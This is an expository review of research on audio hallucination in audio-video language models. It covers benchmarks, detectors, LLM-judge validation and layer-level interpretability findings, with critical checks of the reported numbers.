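The first study of such descriptions came from Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024), in *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*. In January 2024 they gave Video-LLaMA-7B the 1,000 test videos of FAVDBench, a dataset for describing picture and sound in detail, and asked "What do you hear?" about each. They marked every answer as hallucinated or not and sorted the hallucinated ones into three types:

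- Both the object and the action are wrong, such as a crying baby in a clip with no baby.
- The object is right and the action is wrong. For example, the model correctly named a woman but wrongly had her playing a harp.
- The action is right and the object is wrong. For example, the model wrote that a trumpet was playing when the instrument was a tuba.

The last type was the most common. Video-LLaMA often replaced less common instruments with familiar ones such as the piano, violin or drums.

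The paper reports 332 hallucinated sentences in its abstract and conclusion, but 323 in its analysis section. The results of a later experiment favour 332. One automatic detector missed 27 hallucinated sentences among 500 test sentences and had a recall of 83.7%, which implies that 27 / (1 − 0.837), or about 166 of the 500 (33.2%), were hallucinated.

Nishimura and colleagues attribute these errors to the model ignoring the audio and relying on the picture, but some of their examples don't fit this explanation. A picture without a baby can't directly suggest crying, and a person who heard only the audio might also mistake a tuba for a trumpet. About a third of the sentences were wrong, but the researchers didn't repeat the question without the picture, so we don't know how many of those errors came from it.

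### Detecting invented sounds automatically

A detector that receives only the sound and the sentence has no picture to mislead it. Nishimura and colleagues therefore used two existing models, MS-CLAP and LAION-CLAP, which turn a recording and a sentence into vectors $h_a$ and $h_t$ that should be similar if the two match. They flagged a sentence as hallucinated if the cosine similarity fell below a threshold $\alpha$:

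$$\cos(h_a, h_t) < \alpha.$$

Without further training, MS-CLAP reached an F1 of 52.2% and LAION-CLAP 52.9%, compared with 40.3% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 49.8%. LAION-CLAP came close to doing that, flagging 359 of the 500 test sentences, including 220 that were accurate.

Training small extra layers on 400 labelled sentences raised F1 to 87.9% with MS-CLAP and 75.0% with LAION-CLAP. But all the sentences came from one model and one video collection, so the detector may have partly learned which words Video-LLaMA tends to get wrong. The researchers could have tested this by training a detector on the sentences alone. The published error counts also don't match the scores. Tuned MS-CLAP missed 16 hallucinations and raised 11 false alarms, which would give a precision of about 93%, but the paper reports 85.4%.

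The tuned detector still failed on sounds that are hard to tell apart by ear, such as a tractor and a lawnmower. The picture would have helped in these cases, so shielding a detector from misleading pictures also removes some useful information.

A more elaborate detector from September 2026 checks each claim in a description separately. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, apply it to images, video and audio. For a description of a recording, it works in three steps:

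1. GPT-4.1 splits the description into separate claims, 3.5 on average.
2. Three audio-language models (Qwen2-Audio, GAMA and SALMONN) check each claim against the recording and vote.
3. GPT-5.2 reads the votes and the evidence behind them and gives a verdict.

On descriptions of recordings, the full system's F1 scores for hallucinated and accurate claims averaged 74.1%, compared with 77.1% for descriptions of videos and 83.0% for images. It missed 28% of the hallucinated claims about recordings. The best audio model checking claims alone scored 66.3%, and the full system scored only 67.6% when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-5.2 in the last step. Most of the full system's advantage over the audio model therefore came from using the stronger GPT-5.2 to weigh the evidence.

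Yang and colleagues traced the remaining errors on audio to overlapping sounds, ambiguous sounds and mistakes that all three audio models shared. Shared mistakes are a particular risk because those three models, along with a fourth called Pengi, also wrote the descriptions being checked. The benchmark excludes the 24.3% of samples on which annotators disagreed, so ordinary descriptions would probably be harder to check. The models that wrote the descriptions had no picture, so the test doesn't show how well the system would catch a model describing a bark because it saw a silent dog.

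### Sounds in first-person video

In video from a wearable camera, hands and objects often block the view and the camera moves constantly, so sound should matter more than usual. In April 2026, Seth, Mei and colleagues tested four models on such footage in *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*.

In one example, VideoLLaMA2 was asked to describe the sounds of a clip with the audio removed, and it reported digging because digging tools were in view. With the audio restored, it still reported digging and added a barking dog, though neither was in the audio. The dog is harder to attribute to the picture, since the model mentioned it only when it had the audio. The model may have misidentified some other sound.

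The main test has 1,000 questions about 300 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. Some are open-ended, such as "Where is the hissing sound coming from?", and others are yes-or-no questions. Foreground sounds come from the wearer's own actions, and background sounds come from the surroundings. The absent sounds in the questions are plausible for the scene, such as hissing in a kitchen where nothing is frying. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

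| Kind of question | Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | VideoLLaMA2 | MiniCPM (8B) | ImageBind-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground, sound present | 56.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 28.5 |
| Foreground, sound absent | 27.3 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 21.2 |
| Background, sound present | 63.4 | 52.6 | 41.7 | 44.5 |
| Background, sound absent | 39.5 | 30.4 | 29.6 | 20.5 |

Qwen2.5-Omni was the most accurate, but it gave wrong answers to 72.7% of the questions about absent foreground sounds and 60.5% of those about absent background sounds. When Seth and colleagues asked where the music was coming from in a clip without music, VideoLLaMA2 answered that it came from the person's handbag. Qwen2.5-Omni answered that it wasn't sure and suggested a speaker or a phone. The wording of the question implied that there was music, which may have caused part of the error.

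Seth and colleagues take the lower accuracy on foreground sounds as a sign that models rely on visual cues. That is plausible for absent sounds, although ImageBind-LLM did slightly better on absent foreground sounds than on absent background ones. Reliance on visual cues is a poor explanation for errors on sounds that are present, because the source of a foreground sound is usually on screen and the picture should help. The questions also differ, since those about foreground sounds ask which action made the sound, while those about background sounds may only ask whether the sound is there.

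The labels are also uncertain. Qwen2.5-Omni wrote the descriptions of the audio, and Llama 3 70B combined them with human notes on the wearer's actions to produce the questions. The researchers then removed redundant and badly formed questions, which they could do without listening to the clips. If Qwen2.5-Omni left out a real hiss, the hiss could be labelled "absent", and a model that detected it would lose marks. Using Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions as the reference may also have helped it come first on all four kinds of question.

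### Captions for clips with deliberately unsuitable sound

Selvakumar and colleagues used free descriptions as their main test in April 2026. They argue that models can often answer multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions through superficial pattern matching, while a caption shows what the model took from the sound and from the picture. Their test set has 250 intact clips and 250 swapped ones from AudioCaps, a dataset in which five people have described the sound of each clip.

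They paired each picture with a soundtrack that it would be very unlikely to suggest. An embedding model $E$, which turns text into vectors, processed the five sound captions $c_{ij}$ for each soundtrack $i$, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4.1 described each picture, and people corrected its descriptions where necessary. With $v_k$ as the description of picture $k$, the similarity of each possible pair is

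$$M_{ik} = \cos\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} E(c_{ij}),\ E(v_k)\right).$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment, then found the pairing $\pi$ with the lowest total similarity, $\sum_k M_{\pi(k),k}$. The researchers kept the 250 pairs with the lowest similarity, about 0.498. In one of these clips, the picture shows a bird on a wire with its beak open, while the sound is a man talking over running water.

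The prompt was "describe what you see and hear". A language model then scored each caption from 0 to 1 for how well it described the sound and, separately, the picture. For sound, Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 60% on intact clips and 23% on swapped ones. On swapped clips, MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 22.1% and VideoLLaMA 2.1 34.1%.

The paper's headline is that performance falls by "up to 56%" in relative terms, but the Qwen2.5-Omni scores give a larger fall:

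$$\frac{60 - 23}{60} = 61.7\%.$$

Rounding can't explain the difference, because even scores of 59.5% and 23.5% would give a fall of 60.5%, not 56%. The headline refers to a chart of several models, and the text doesn't explain the calculation. A different set of clips or a separate scoring run could account for the difference, but quoting the two scores is safer.

In one example, a VideoLLaMA model described the sound in a clip of a dog chasing a chicken around a yard. With the original soundtrack, it reported barking, growling and clucking but missed a man laughing. It scored 0.8 for sound, although it could have guessed all three sounds from the picture. When the researchers replaced the soundtrack with typing on a keyboard, the model still named barking as the main sound and scored 0.

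The two averages also come from different soundtracks, so some of the gap could be because the substitute sounds were harder to describe. Captioning the same soundtracks with a blank picture would have measured this. The researchers' measurements inside the model suggest that it registered much of the substitute sound, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### What the LLM judge can miss

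Qwen3-32B judged each caption by comparing it with the human descriptions of the sound, without receiving the clip itself. In the worked examples in its prompt, a caption that correctly described an engine but added wind noise scored 0.80. Another, which mentioned a drill but missed music and a man speaking and invented birdsong, rustling and a sigh, scored 0.25. The 23% is therefore an average of partial marks, not the share of captions that contained an invented sound.

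To validate the judge, two graduate students scored 200 captions, half from intact clips and half from swapped ones. The Spearman correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for the picture, where 1 means that both sets of scores rank the captions in the same order. This check is weaker than it looks, though Selvakumar and colleagues call the alignment strong.

The students read the same texts as the judge and never saw or heard the clips, so the correlation can't reveal gaps in the reference descriptions. *Omni-Captioner* (2025), a project on detailed audio-visual captions, lists such gaps as an unsolved problem, because a real detail missing from the reference looks the same as an invented one. *AudioCapBench* (2026), a benchmark for describing recordings, has the same weakness, because its instructions tell the judge to count any sound that the reference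 captions don't support as a hallucination. If the siren scene had a faint engine hum that the annotators left out, a model that reported it would lose marks.

A correlation between rankings is also weak evidence that the scores are at the right level. If the judge had halved every mark the students gave, the correlation would still be 1. In the caption benchmark *MMAC* (2026), four LLM judges and a group of people ranked eight models almost identically but used the scale differently. The finding that captions are worse on swapped clips is therefore more reliable than the estimate that the true quality of those captions is 23%.

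Mixing the two kinds of clip can raise the correlation too. Suppose the judge and the students both scored all 100 intact captions above all 100 swapped ones, but agreed on nothing within either group. The ranks within each group would be random, and the two group averages would each lie 50 places from the overall average. The expected correlation would be

$$\rho = \frac{50^2}{(200^2 - 1)/12} = 0.75.$$

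Real scores overlap between the groups, so this effect is probably smaller in practice. But the published figure doesn't measure how well the judge ranks captions within the swapped set, where the errors of interest occur.

A comparison with listeners would be more informative. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) had people listen to the raw recording, read two captions and choose the better one. The judge read only the caption and written information about the recording that the listeners never saw. This design can expose a judge that rewards fluent details nobody can hear.

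*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of hallucination in audio-language models, also compared its judge with human labels and used the disagreements to rewrite the judge's scoring rules. That should improve the judge, but its agreement with the human labels on those same answers would overstate how well it scores new ones.

### Which stream a description resembles

A low score for sound doesn't show whether the errors came from the picture, so *Devils in Question Relay* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared each caption of a mismatched clip with two references, one for the stream the model had to describe and one for the stream it had to ignore. The comparison used CIDEr, which scores a caption by the phrases it shares with a reference and gives rarer phrases more weight.

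| Model and task | Overlap with the right reference | Overlap with the misleading reference |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2, describe the sound | 13.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B), describe the sound | 17.7 | 5.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2, describe the picture | 32.9 | 5.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B), describe the picture | 29.3 | 3.70 |

VideoLLaMA2's descriptions of the sound overlapped more with the misleading reference than with the correct one. Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions overlapped much less with the misleading reference than VideoLLaMA2's did, but only slightly more with the correct one. Selvakumar and colleagues rejected CIDEr because it depends on wording, and people can describe the same sound in many ways. It is still useful here because it distinguishes a caption that describes the picture instead of the sound from one that is simply poor.

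A model could score well on describing the picture without using the audio. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026), a paper on training models to use sound, points out that purely visual captions will easily match references that cover only the video.

### When guessing is the task

Sometimes people want a model to guess the sound. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing from Silence*, gave models silent videos and asked them to caption the sound that would go with each one. Systems that generate soundtracks for silent video work better with such a caption, which a person would otherwise have to write.

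One study scored captions on AudioCaps by their CLAP similarity to the real recording. Human captions scored 0.591. Without special training, GPT-4o scored 0.244, VideoLLaMA2 0.252 and InternVL2.5 0.254, partly because these models tended to describe colours and shapes instead of sounds. Training VideoLLaMA2 on real captions raised its score to 0.404, and training it to list the visible objects and then the likely sounds before writing the caption raised it to 0.424.

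A model with no audio can therefore reach well over half the human score on intact AudioCaps clips. For the siren scene, "a dog barks as a car drives past" would be a reasonable answer to the request from Ren and colleagues. The same answer would be a hallucination if the model had the soundtrack and were asked what it could hear.

### Captions compared with fixed questions

A caption can show several errors at once. One swapped clip from Selvakumar and colleagues shows a helicopter flying over a city, while the soundtrack has a baby yelling and a boy talking. Asked to describe the sound, Qwen2.5-Omni reported a "clear and distinct" helicopter, along with background noise that included a child speaking and some music. The child's speech was in the soundtrack, but the model had invented the helicopter sound from the picture, and the music was in neither stream. The model would have failed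 a test that asked only whether the helicopter was making a sound, but it might well have passed one that asked only whether a child was speaking.

Captions may also reveal a stronger effect of the picture than direct questions do. Selvakumar and colleagues report that models answered 75.6% of AVHBench's sound questions correctly with the picture and 73.0% without it, so the picture did not appear to reduce accuracy. A question such as "Is the dog making sound?" names the sound to check, but a model asked for a description must choose what to mention. However, sound and picture conflicted much more strongly in the swapped clips of their caption test than in AVHBench's clips. To show that the format makes the difference, they would need to use both kinds of prompt on the same clips.

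Omissions in a caption are easier to interpret if the model is also asked fixed questions. If a caption of the siren scene leaves out the siren, the model may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but prioritized the dog. Asking directly about the siren would help show which happened.

Caption length also affects how often a caption contains an error. If each claim has an independent probability $p$ of being false, the probability that a caption with $n$ claims has at least one false claim is

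$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each claim independently has a probability $p$ = 10% of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 27% for a description with three claims and 57% for one with eight. A model that writes "there is some background noise" will rarely be wrong, but its description won't be much use. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a milder version of this in *MMAC*, where its precision was competitive but it mentioned too few of the sounds to score well overall.

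The test in *Omni-Captioner* combines the two formats by removing details from a written description and asking a model to fill each gap from a list of options that includes "Not Given". The fixed options make scoring simple, and "Not Given" lets a model leave a detail out instead of guessing. The test can catch a wrong detail about something in the clip, but a model won't lose marks for inventing a whole event if no gap covers it.

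## Misleading speech, long videos and false claims in the question

Most of the sounds in the tests so far are noises such as barks, engines and thuds. A bark suggests little more than that a dog is nearby at that moment, but speech can mention an object that never appears, an action that ended a minute ago or one that comes later. A model that treats spoken words as a guide to what is on screen will therefore make errors that environmental-sound benchmarks such as AVHBench can't reveal. The user's question can also mislead a model if it contains a false detail about the clip.

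### Cooking instructions that don't match the picture

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented *SVHalluc*, a test of misleading speech, at the computer-vision conference CVPR. It has 2,405 questions about clips from YouCook2, a collection of narrated cooking videos. A GPT model extracted the objects and actions from descriptions of each clip's speech and picture, and people checked the finished questions.

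In one of their examples, a cook tells viewers to roll out the dough until it is about three-quarters of a centimetre thick. Suppose she says this while she is still cutting the dough in half, and rolls it out later. The six tasks would then work as follows:

- **Whole speech.** Does the speech describe the events in the video? The answer is "yes" for the original soundtrack and "no" for one from another video.
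- **Named object.** Is the rolling pin visible? The "no" items name something that the speech mentions but the picture never shows.
- **Combined event.** Is a given event visible? The "no" items join an action from one stream to an object from the other. If the soundtrack came from a video about onions, "fry the dough" could be one.
- **Same time.** Is the described event happening while she speaks? No.
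- **Past, present or future.** When does the described event happen? In the future.
- **Action during the speech.** What is happening on screen while she speaks? "Cut the dough in half" is right, "roll the dough out" is the trap, and "grill the burgers" comes from another video.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the score for random guessing in brackets.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | Video-SALMONN 2 | Video-SALMONN | VideoLLaMA2 |
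|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole speech (50) | 93.1 | 55.1 | 77.7 | 53.9 | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| Named object (50) | 86.1 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 49.8 | 67.6 |
| Combined event (50) | 78.6 | 74.3 | 72.3 | 72.8 | 61.1 | 73.0 |
| Same time (50) | 85.2 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Past, present or future (33.3) | 53.9 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Action during the speech (33.3) | 69.3 | 61.8 | 53.1 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 45.7 |

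All five open models scored at chance on the "same time" task, but not all for the same reason. The published recall and accuracy imply that Qwen3-Omni answered "yes" to every aligned clip and to about 98% of the misaligned ones. It also called about 98% of shifted clips synchronised in THUD. Qwen2.5-Omni answered "yes" to about half of each kind, so it showed no bias towards "yes" but also no sign of telling them apart.

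Qwen3-Omni also did much worse than the older Qwen2.5-Omni on the whole-speech task, accepting about 90% of the soundtracks from other videos, compared with about 31% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on every task, but it misplaced nearly half of the events on the "past, present or future" task.

### How speech interferes

Qwen3-Omni's failures don't seem to come from poor speech recognition. Zhang and colleagues found about nine word errors per hundred words when they compared its transcripts with those of Whisper, a dedicated speech recogniser. Qwen3-Omni's estimates of when the speech occurred also overlapped closely with those of a speech detector. Adding Whisper's transcript to the prompt left the model's scores on the "whole speech" and "same time" tasks near chance.

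They also removed one stream at a time. The table shows the three tasks on which Qwen3-Omni had scored well above chance.

| Input to Qwen3-Omni | Named object | Combined event | Action during the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams | 79.5 | 74.3 | 61.8 |
| Both streams and a transcript | 83.1 | 76.4 | 49.7 |
| Picture only | 84.9 | 87.1 | 47.2 |
| Sound only | 49.3 | 80.3 | 50.5 |

Removing the speech raised accuracy on combined events by nearly 13 points, which is good evidence that the narration led the model to report events that never appeared. This is audio-driven video hallucination caused by words instead of noises.

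The paper's text reports that accuracy on combined events fell when the model had only the sound, but its table shows a rise from 74.3% to 80.3%. A rise makes sense because each half of a false event such as "fry the dough" is supported by a different stream, so removing either stream leaves only half of the event supported. Some false events may also seem odd enough to reject without any evidence, but Zhang and colleagues report no run with the question alone that would show how many.

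Other researchers have begun to use the benchmark. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), a paper on correcting answers during generation, uses it alongside AVHBench and CMM.

### True events joined in a false way

In a long video the same people, places and sounds keep returning, so a model can recall real events and still connect them wrongly. *OmniHalluc-L* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) tests for this with 1,800 pairs of claims about 638 videos, which average about 24 minutes. A model must answer "yes" or "no" to each claim without knowing that it belongs to a pair.

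To make a pair, they cut each video into overlapping 100-second windows and have the sound and the picture described separately. They then write a claim that the video supports and a counterfactual that changes only how the evidence is connected. In a half-hour film of the street from the siren scene, the supported claim might be "the siren passes while the woman is walking her dog". If she also unlocks a car at another point, the counterfactual could be "the siren passes while the woman is unlocking the car". All three events happen, and only the timing in the second claim is false. Other counterfactuals attach a sound to the wrong scene or a remark to the wrong speaker. Human checkers confirm that each counterfactual is plausible and differs from the supported claim only in how the evidence is connected.

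A model gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. A model that ignores the video and answers "yes" with probability $q$ will solve a share

$$q(1 - q)$$

of the pairs. This is 25% at most, when $q$ is one half, and 0% for a model that always gives the same answer.

| Model | Input | Pairs solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Picture and sound | 76.5 |
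| Gemini 3 Flash | Picture and sound | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Picture and sound | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Picture and sound | 41.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Picture and sound | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | Picture and sound | 32.1 |
| OmniVinci | Picture and sound | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | Picture and sound | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | Picture only | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Picture only | 26.3 |
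| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | Picture only | 24.5 |

Qwen3-VL, which receives no sound, scored close to two of the open omni-modal models. It solved 46.9% of the pairs about whether the same person reappears, compared with 48.4% for Qwen3-Omni, so the sound may do little to help models answer those items.

Dong and colleagues also asked the Qwen omni-modal models about the claims without any video, and they take the models' scores, far below 25%, as evidence that the wording alone doesn't give away the answers. This check is weaker than it looks, because a model that answers "yes" to 95% of the claims can't solve more than 10% of the pairs, whatever clues the wording contains.

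It is harder to say how much of the difficulty comes from video length. Sparse sampling contributes, because 256 frames spread over 24 minutes are almost six seconds apart, and accuracy rose when the models received more frames. But Dong and colleagues don't break the scores down by video length, and accuracy isn't consistently lower on questions that span distant moments. Qwen3-Omni solved 44.1% of the pairs that require tracking a speaker or source across distant moments, but 37.8% of those about the timing of sound and picture.

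### Disturbing the sound to judge an answer

Dong and colleagues also propose a way to estimate whether a model's "yes" deserves trust, called modality-perturbation reliability calibration (MPRC). It leaves the model itself unchanged and works in four steps:

1. Ask the model about the claim with the intact video, and record the margin between its scores for the two answers, $m_0 = \ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}$.
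2. Keep the picture, disturb the sound and ask again. The disturbances move the whole soundtrack by 30 or 60 seconds, move segments of it by 60 or 90 seconds, or exchange neighbouring 60-second segments.
3. Ask once more with only the text of the claim.
4. Give the answers, the margins and the changes in margin to a small classifier, which decides whether the video supports the claim. The classifier learns from labelled claims about other videos.

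For example, if moving the siren by a minute leaves the model just as sure that the siren passes during the dog walk, its "yes" probably didn't depend on when the siren sounded.

MPRC raised the share of pairs Qwen3-Omni answered correctly from 41.6% to 51.1%, and Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) from 32.1% to 36.2%, with smaller gains for OmniVinci and larger ones for MiniCPM-o. The disturbed soundtracks added only 1.4 and 1.1 points for the two Qwen models, since the classifier reached 49.7% and 35.1% without those features. Much of the remaining gain may come from resetting the threshold for "yes", because a model that says "yes" too often gets pairs wrong even when it scores the true claim above the false one. The method also needs labelled examples from the benchmark it is applied to and access to the model's scores, which Dong and colleagues didn't have for Gemini.

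### Questions that contain a false detail

OmniHalluc-L presents its claims openly for checking. *Senses Wide Shut*, from May 2026, instead hides the false claim in the background of a question about something else. Nguyen and colleagues built its benchmark, IMAVB, from 500 movie clips of one to five minutes each.

In one clip, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt, and the standard question asks what colour dress the woman in the doorway is wearing at that moment. The misleading question is identical except that it describes the polo shirt as blue. The sound questions work the same way. One asks what the man says next as "a delicate string melody swells", and the misleading version replaces the melody with a loud drumbeat.

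Every question has four ordinary answer options and two that object to the question, one for a wrong visual detail and one for a wrong audio detail. The correct answer to a misleading question is the objection that matches its error. Each clip has a standard question and a misleading question about both the visuals and the audio, for a total of 2,000 questions. Qwen3.5-27B wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them all against the clips, flagged 198 and rewrote 63.

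The table gives accuracy in per cent on standard questions, then on misleading ones. Random guessing would score 16.7%.

| Model | Questions about the picture | Questions about the sound |
|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0 → 6.8 | 71.6 → 0.0 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 → 6.6 | 71.4 → 0.0 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8 → 9.0 | 69.0 → 0.0 |
| Video-SALMONN 2 | 69.8 → 16.2 | 66.6 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 → 16.0 | 69.0 → 0.6 |
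| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 66.0 → 13.8 | 66.8 → 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 → 9.0 | 54.2 → 6.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 → 72.8 | 46.6 → 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 → 94.0 | 53.8 → 48.6 |

Seven of the open models almost never objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni objected far more often but answered only about half or fewer of the standard questions correctly, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the models objecting when nothing was wrong. Qwen3-Omni's behaviour depended partly on the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled them, its score on false visual details fell from 72.8% to 43.5%, and its score on standard visual questions rose from 40.6% to 52.6%.

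Every model was worse at catching false details about the sound than about the picture, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A model that notices the wrong music but picks the answer that objects to a visual detail scores zero, and Qwen3-Omni chose the visual objection 3 to 30 times as often as the audio one. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that the audio details are more abstract. A style of music, for example, is harder to verify than the colour of a shirt.

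Average accuracy on standard visual questions fell from 75.6% for the shortest clips (under 100 seconds) to 65.0% for the longest (over three minutes), and on standard audio questions from 68.6% to 61.9%. Accuracy on misleading questions stayed at about 10% for visual ones and 1% for audio ones. The paper reports these figures as averages over all eight open models, but they match its main results only if Qwen3-Omni is left out.

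### Trusting the text, or trusting the other stream?

When a model reports a bark because the video shows a dog, the picture has overridden the sound. A false claim in the question adds a third possible source of error, the text. Yan and colleagues note that earlier studies of image-and-text models agree that these models rely too heavily on text.

Failing to object doesn't show that the model believed the text. The woman's dress is red whatever colour the polo shirt is, so a model that answers "red" may have noticed the mistake and still answered the question. *MISHAP-Bench* avoids this problem for audio-only models by checking whether the evidence supports the claims in a free-text response. By that standard, "red" contains no false claim. Nguyen and colleagues accept that objecting is not the only reasonable response, but point out that the option to object was always available.

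Two of their experiments help separate the explanations. In one, they removed the stream the question wasn't about. If the picture were overriding the sound, a model should catch more false details about the sound once the picture is gone. In the other, they kept both streams and warned the model that the question's premise might be wrong, which should make it rely less on the text. The table compares the change in accuracy on misleading questions, in percentage points.

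| Model | False visual detail: warning | False visual detail: sound removed | False audio detail: warning | False audio detail: picture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +24.8 | +6.2 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | +14.2 | +5.4 | +18.4 | +0.6 |
| OmniVinci | +7.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +7.2 | +2.0 | +18.2 | +14.4 |
| Video-SALMONN 2 | +6.0 | +6.4 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +4.8 | −4.4 | +0.8 | −5.8 |
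| OLA | +3.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | +2.2 | −1.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

Visual dominance can't be the main reason most of these models miss false details about sound, because seven of the eight still caught fewer than 2% of them without the picture. Only Qwen3-Omni improved substantially, from 23.6% to 38.0%.

The warning helped more than removing a stream in most cases where either had much effect. Qwen2.5-Omni caught 40.8% of false visual details after the warning, up from 16.0%, and lost only 6 points on standard visual questions. It evidently had some of the information it needed but had been answering as if the text were true. This is harder to conclude for sound, where the warning did almost nothing for six of the models. The warning also told models which option to choose if they found a mismatch, so some of its effect may come from clearer instructions.

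Asking directly whether the description was accurate worked poorly. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly judged 95.4% of the true visual descriptions and 5.8% of the false ones, which is close to always answering "true". When the prompt also asked for a short explanation, it correctly judged 17.6% of the true descriptions and 92.2% of the false ones. Simply trusting the text would not explain this switch to rejecting nearly everything. Across all the items, the eight models scored between 50.0% and 58.1% without the explanation and between 51.4% and 55.2% with it, where guessing would score 50%.

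Nguyen and colleagues never tested the models on the questions without the picture and sound, which would show how often a model objects because of the wording alone. A simple text classifier could tell standard questions from misleading ones with 73.4% accuracy for the picture and 71.4% for the sound, so some of Gemini's objections could have come from details that sounded unlikely.

A benchmark can also keep the false claim out of the question. The item-writing instructions for *C3PO* (2026) limit each question to 12 words and forbid it to set the scene, state a premise or hint at a discrepancy. If a model answers such a question wrongly, the false detail can't have come from the question. On IMAVB, a wrong answer might mean that the model never detected the mismatch, but its hidden states suggest that it often did, more clearly for the picture than for the sound.

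## What happens inside the model when the streams conflict

A model that reports a barking dog and leaves out the siren may never have registered the siren, or it may have registered the siren and then written its description from the picture. The first problem requires a better audio encoder or more training on sound, while a change to how the model produces text might be enough to fix the second. The caption would be the same in both cases, so researchers need the model's internal vectors to tell them apart. Companies such as Google don't provide these vectors for models like Gemini, so the evidence comes from models with openly available weights.

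### Three ways to examine the layers

Attention, the operation through which a token takes in information from earlier ones, works with weights. For a new token $t$ and an earlier token $j$, each layer computes a weight $\alpha_{tj}$ and uses it to form a weighted sum:

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj} + M_{tj}}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{ti} + M_{ti}}}, \qquad a_t = \sum_{j} \alpha_{tj} v_j.$$

Here $s_{tj}$ measures how well the two tokens match, $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies, and $M_{tj}$ is a mask that is normally 0 for every earlier token. The weights add up to 100%, so a researcher can calculate the share that goes to the audio, the picture and the words of the prompt. People call each share the model's attention to that stream.

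The logit lens decodes a vector from a middle layer into a word by applying the output matrix $W_U$, which a model normally uses only after its last layer, and taking the top-scoring word. If the vector at an audio token decodes to "siren", that layer already holds something close to the word.

In attention knockout, the researcher blocks one route through the model and records how the answer changes. To block the audio, for example, the researcher sets $M_{tj} = -\infty$ for every new token $t$ and every audio token $j$, which makes those attention weights zero in the chosen layers. If the answer changes, the model was using that route. A knockout can support a claim about causes because it intervenes in the model, while the lens and the attention shares only describe the model as it runs normally.

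### Attention to the sound fades after the first layers

Selvakumar and colleagues applied all three methods to the intact and swapped clips from their caption test, mainly with the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni. While the model wrote its descriptions, audio tokens received 40–50% of the attention in layers 0 to 5 and almost none after that. Attention to the picture rose through the middle layers and reached 20–40% in layers 15 to 30. The prompt received 60–100% in every layer, although it had the fewest tokens. These ranges can't all be exact, because 60% for the prompt and 50% for the audio add up to more than 100%, but the pattern is clear enough.

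A token's influence depends on $\alpha_{tj} v_j$, so a small weight on a distinctive vector can matter more than a large weight on an uninformative one. The attention shares therefore don't establish that the model uses the sound early and then ignores it. In Selvakumar and colleagues' knockouts, described below, blocking attention to the audio does the most damage in the final layers, where the audio's share of attention is close to zero.

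Large attention shares can be misleading too. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) inserted text unrelated to the question into a model's input. Wherever the text was inserted, the model gave it more attention than it gave the video or audio. If irrelevant text attracts attention, the prompt's 60–100% share and the picture's 20–40% share are poor evidence of how much each shaped the description.

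### Reading the sound from the audio tokens

The lens gives better evidence that the model registered the sound. At the audio positions, Selvakumar and colleagues found words for sound sources, such as "drill", "engine", "horse" and "keyboard". Words for actions, such as "typing", appeared less consistently, and descriptions such as "rock music" were rare. Some of the words were Chinese, which they attribute to the large amount of Chinese text in Qwen's training data.

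According to the paper's abstract, this information emerges in intermediate layers, but according to its results section, it mostly emerges in the last five. That leaves the model few layers in which to use it as a word. In the early layers, where attention to the audio was highest, the lens could not yet decode the sounds. The audio vectors may have encoded them there in a form the lens would miss.

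An LLM judge then checked how many of the sounds in the human reference captions appeared among the decoded words. The table compares this score with the score for the written descriptions of swapped clips.

| Model | Reference sounds found in the decoded words (%) | Score of the written description of the sound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 61.4 | 23 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4 | 22.1 |
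| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9 | 34.1 |

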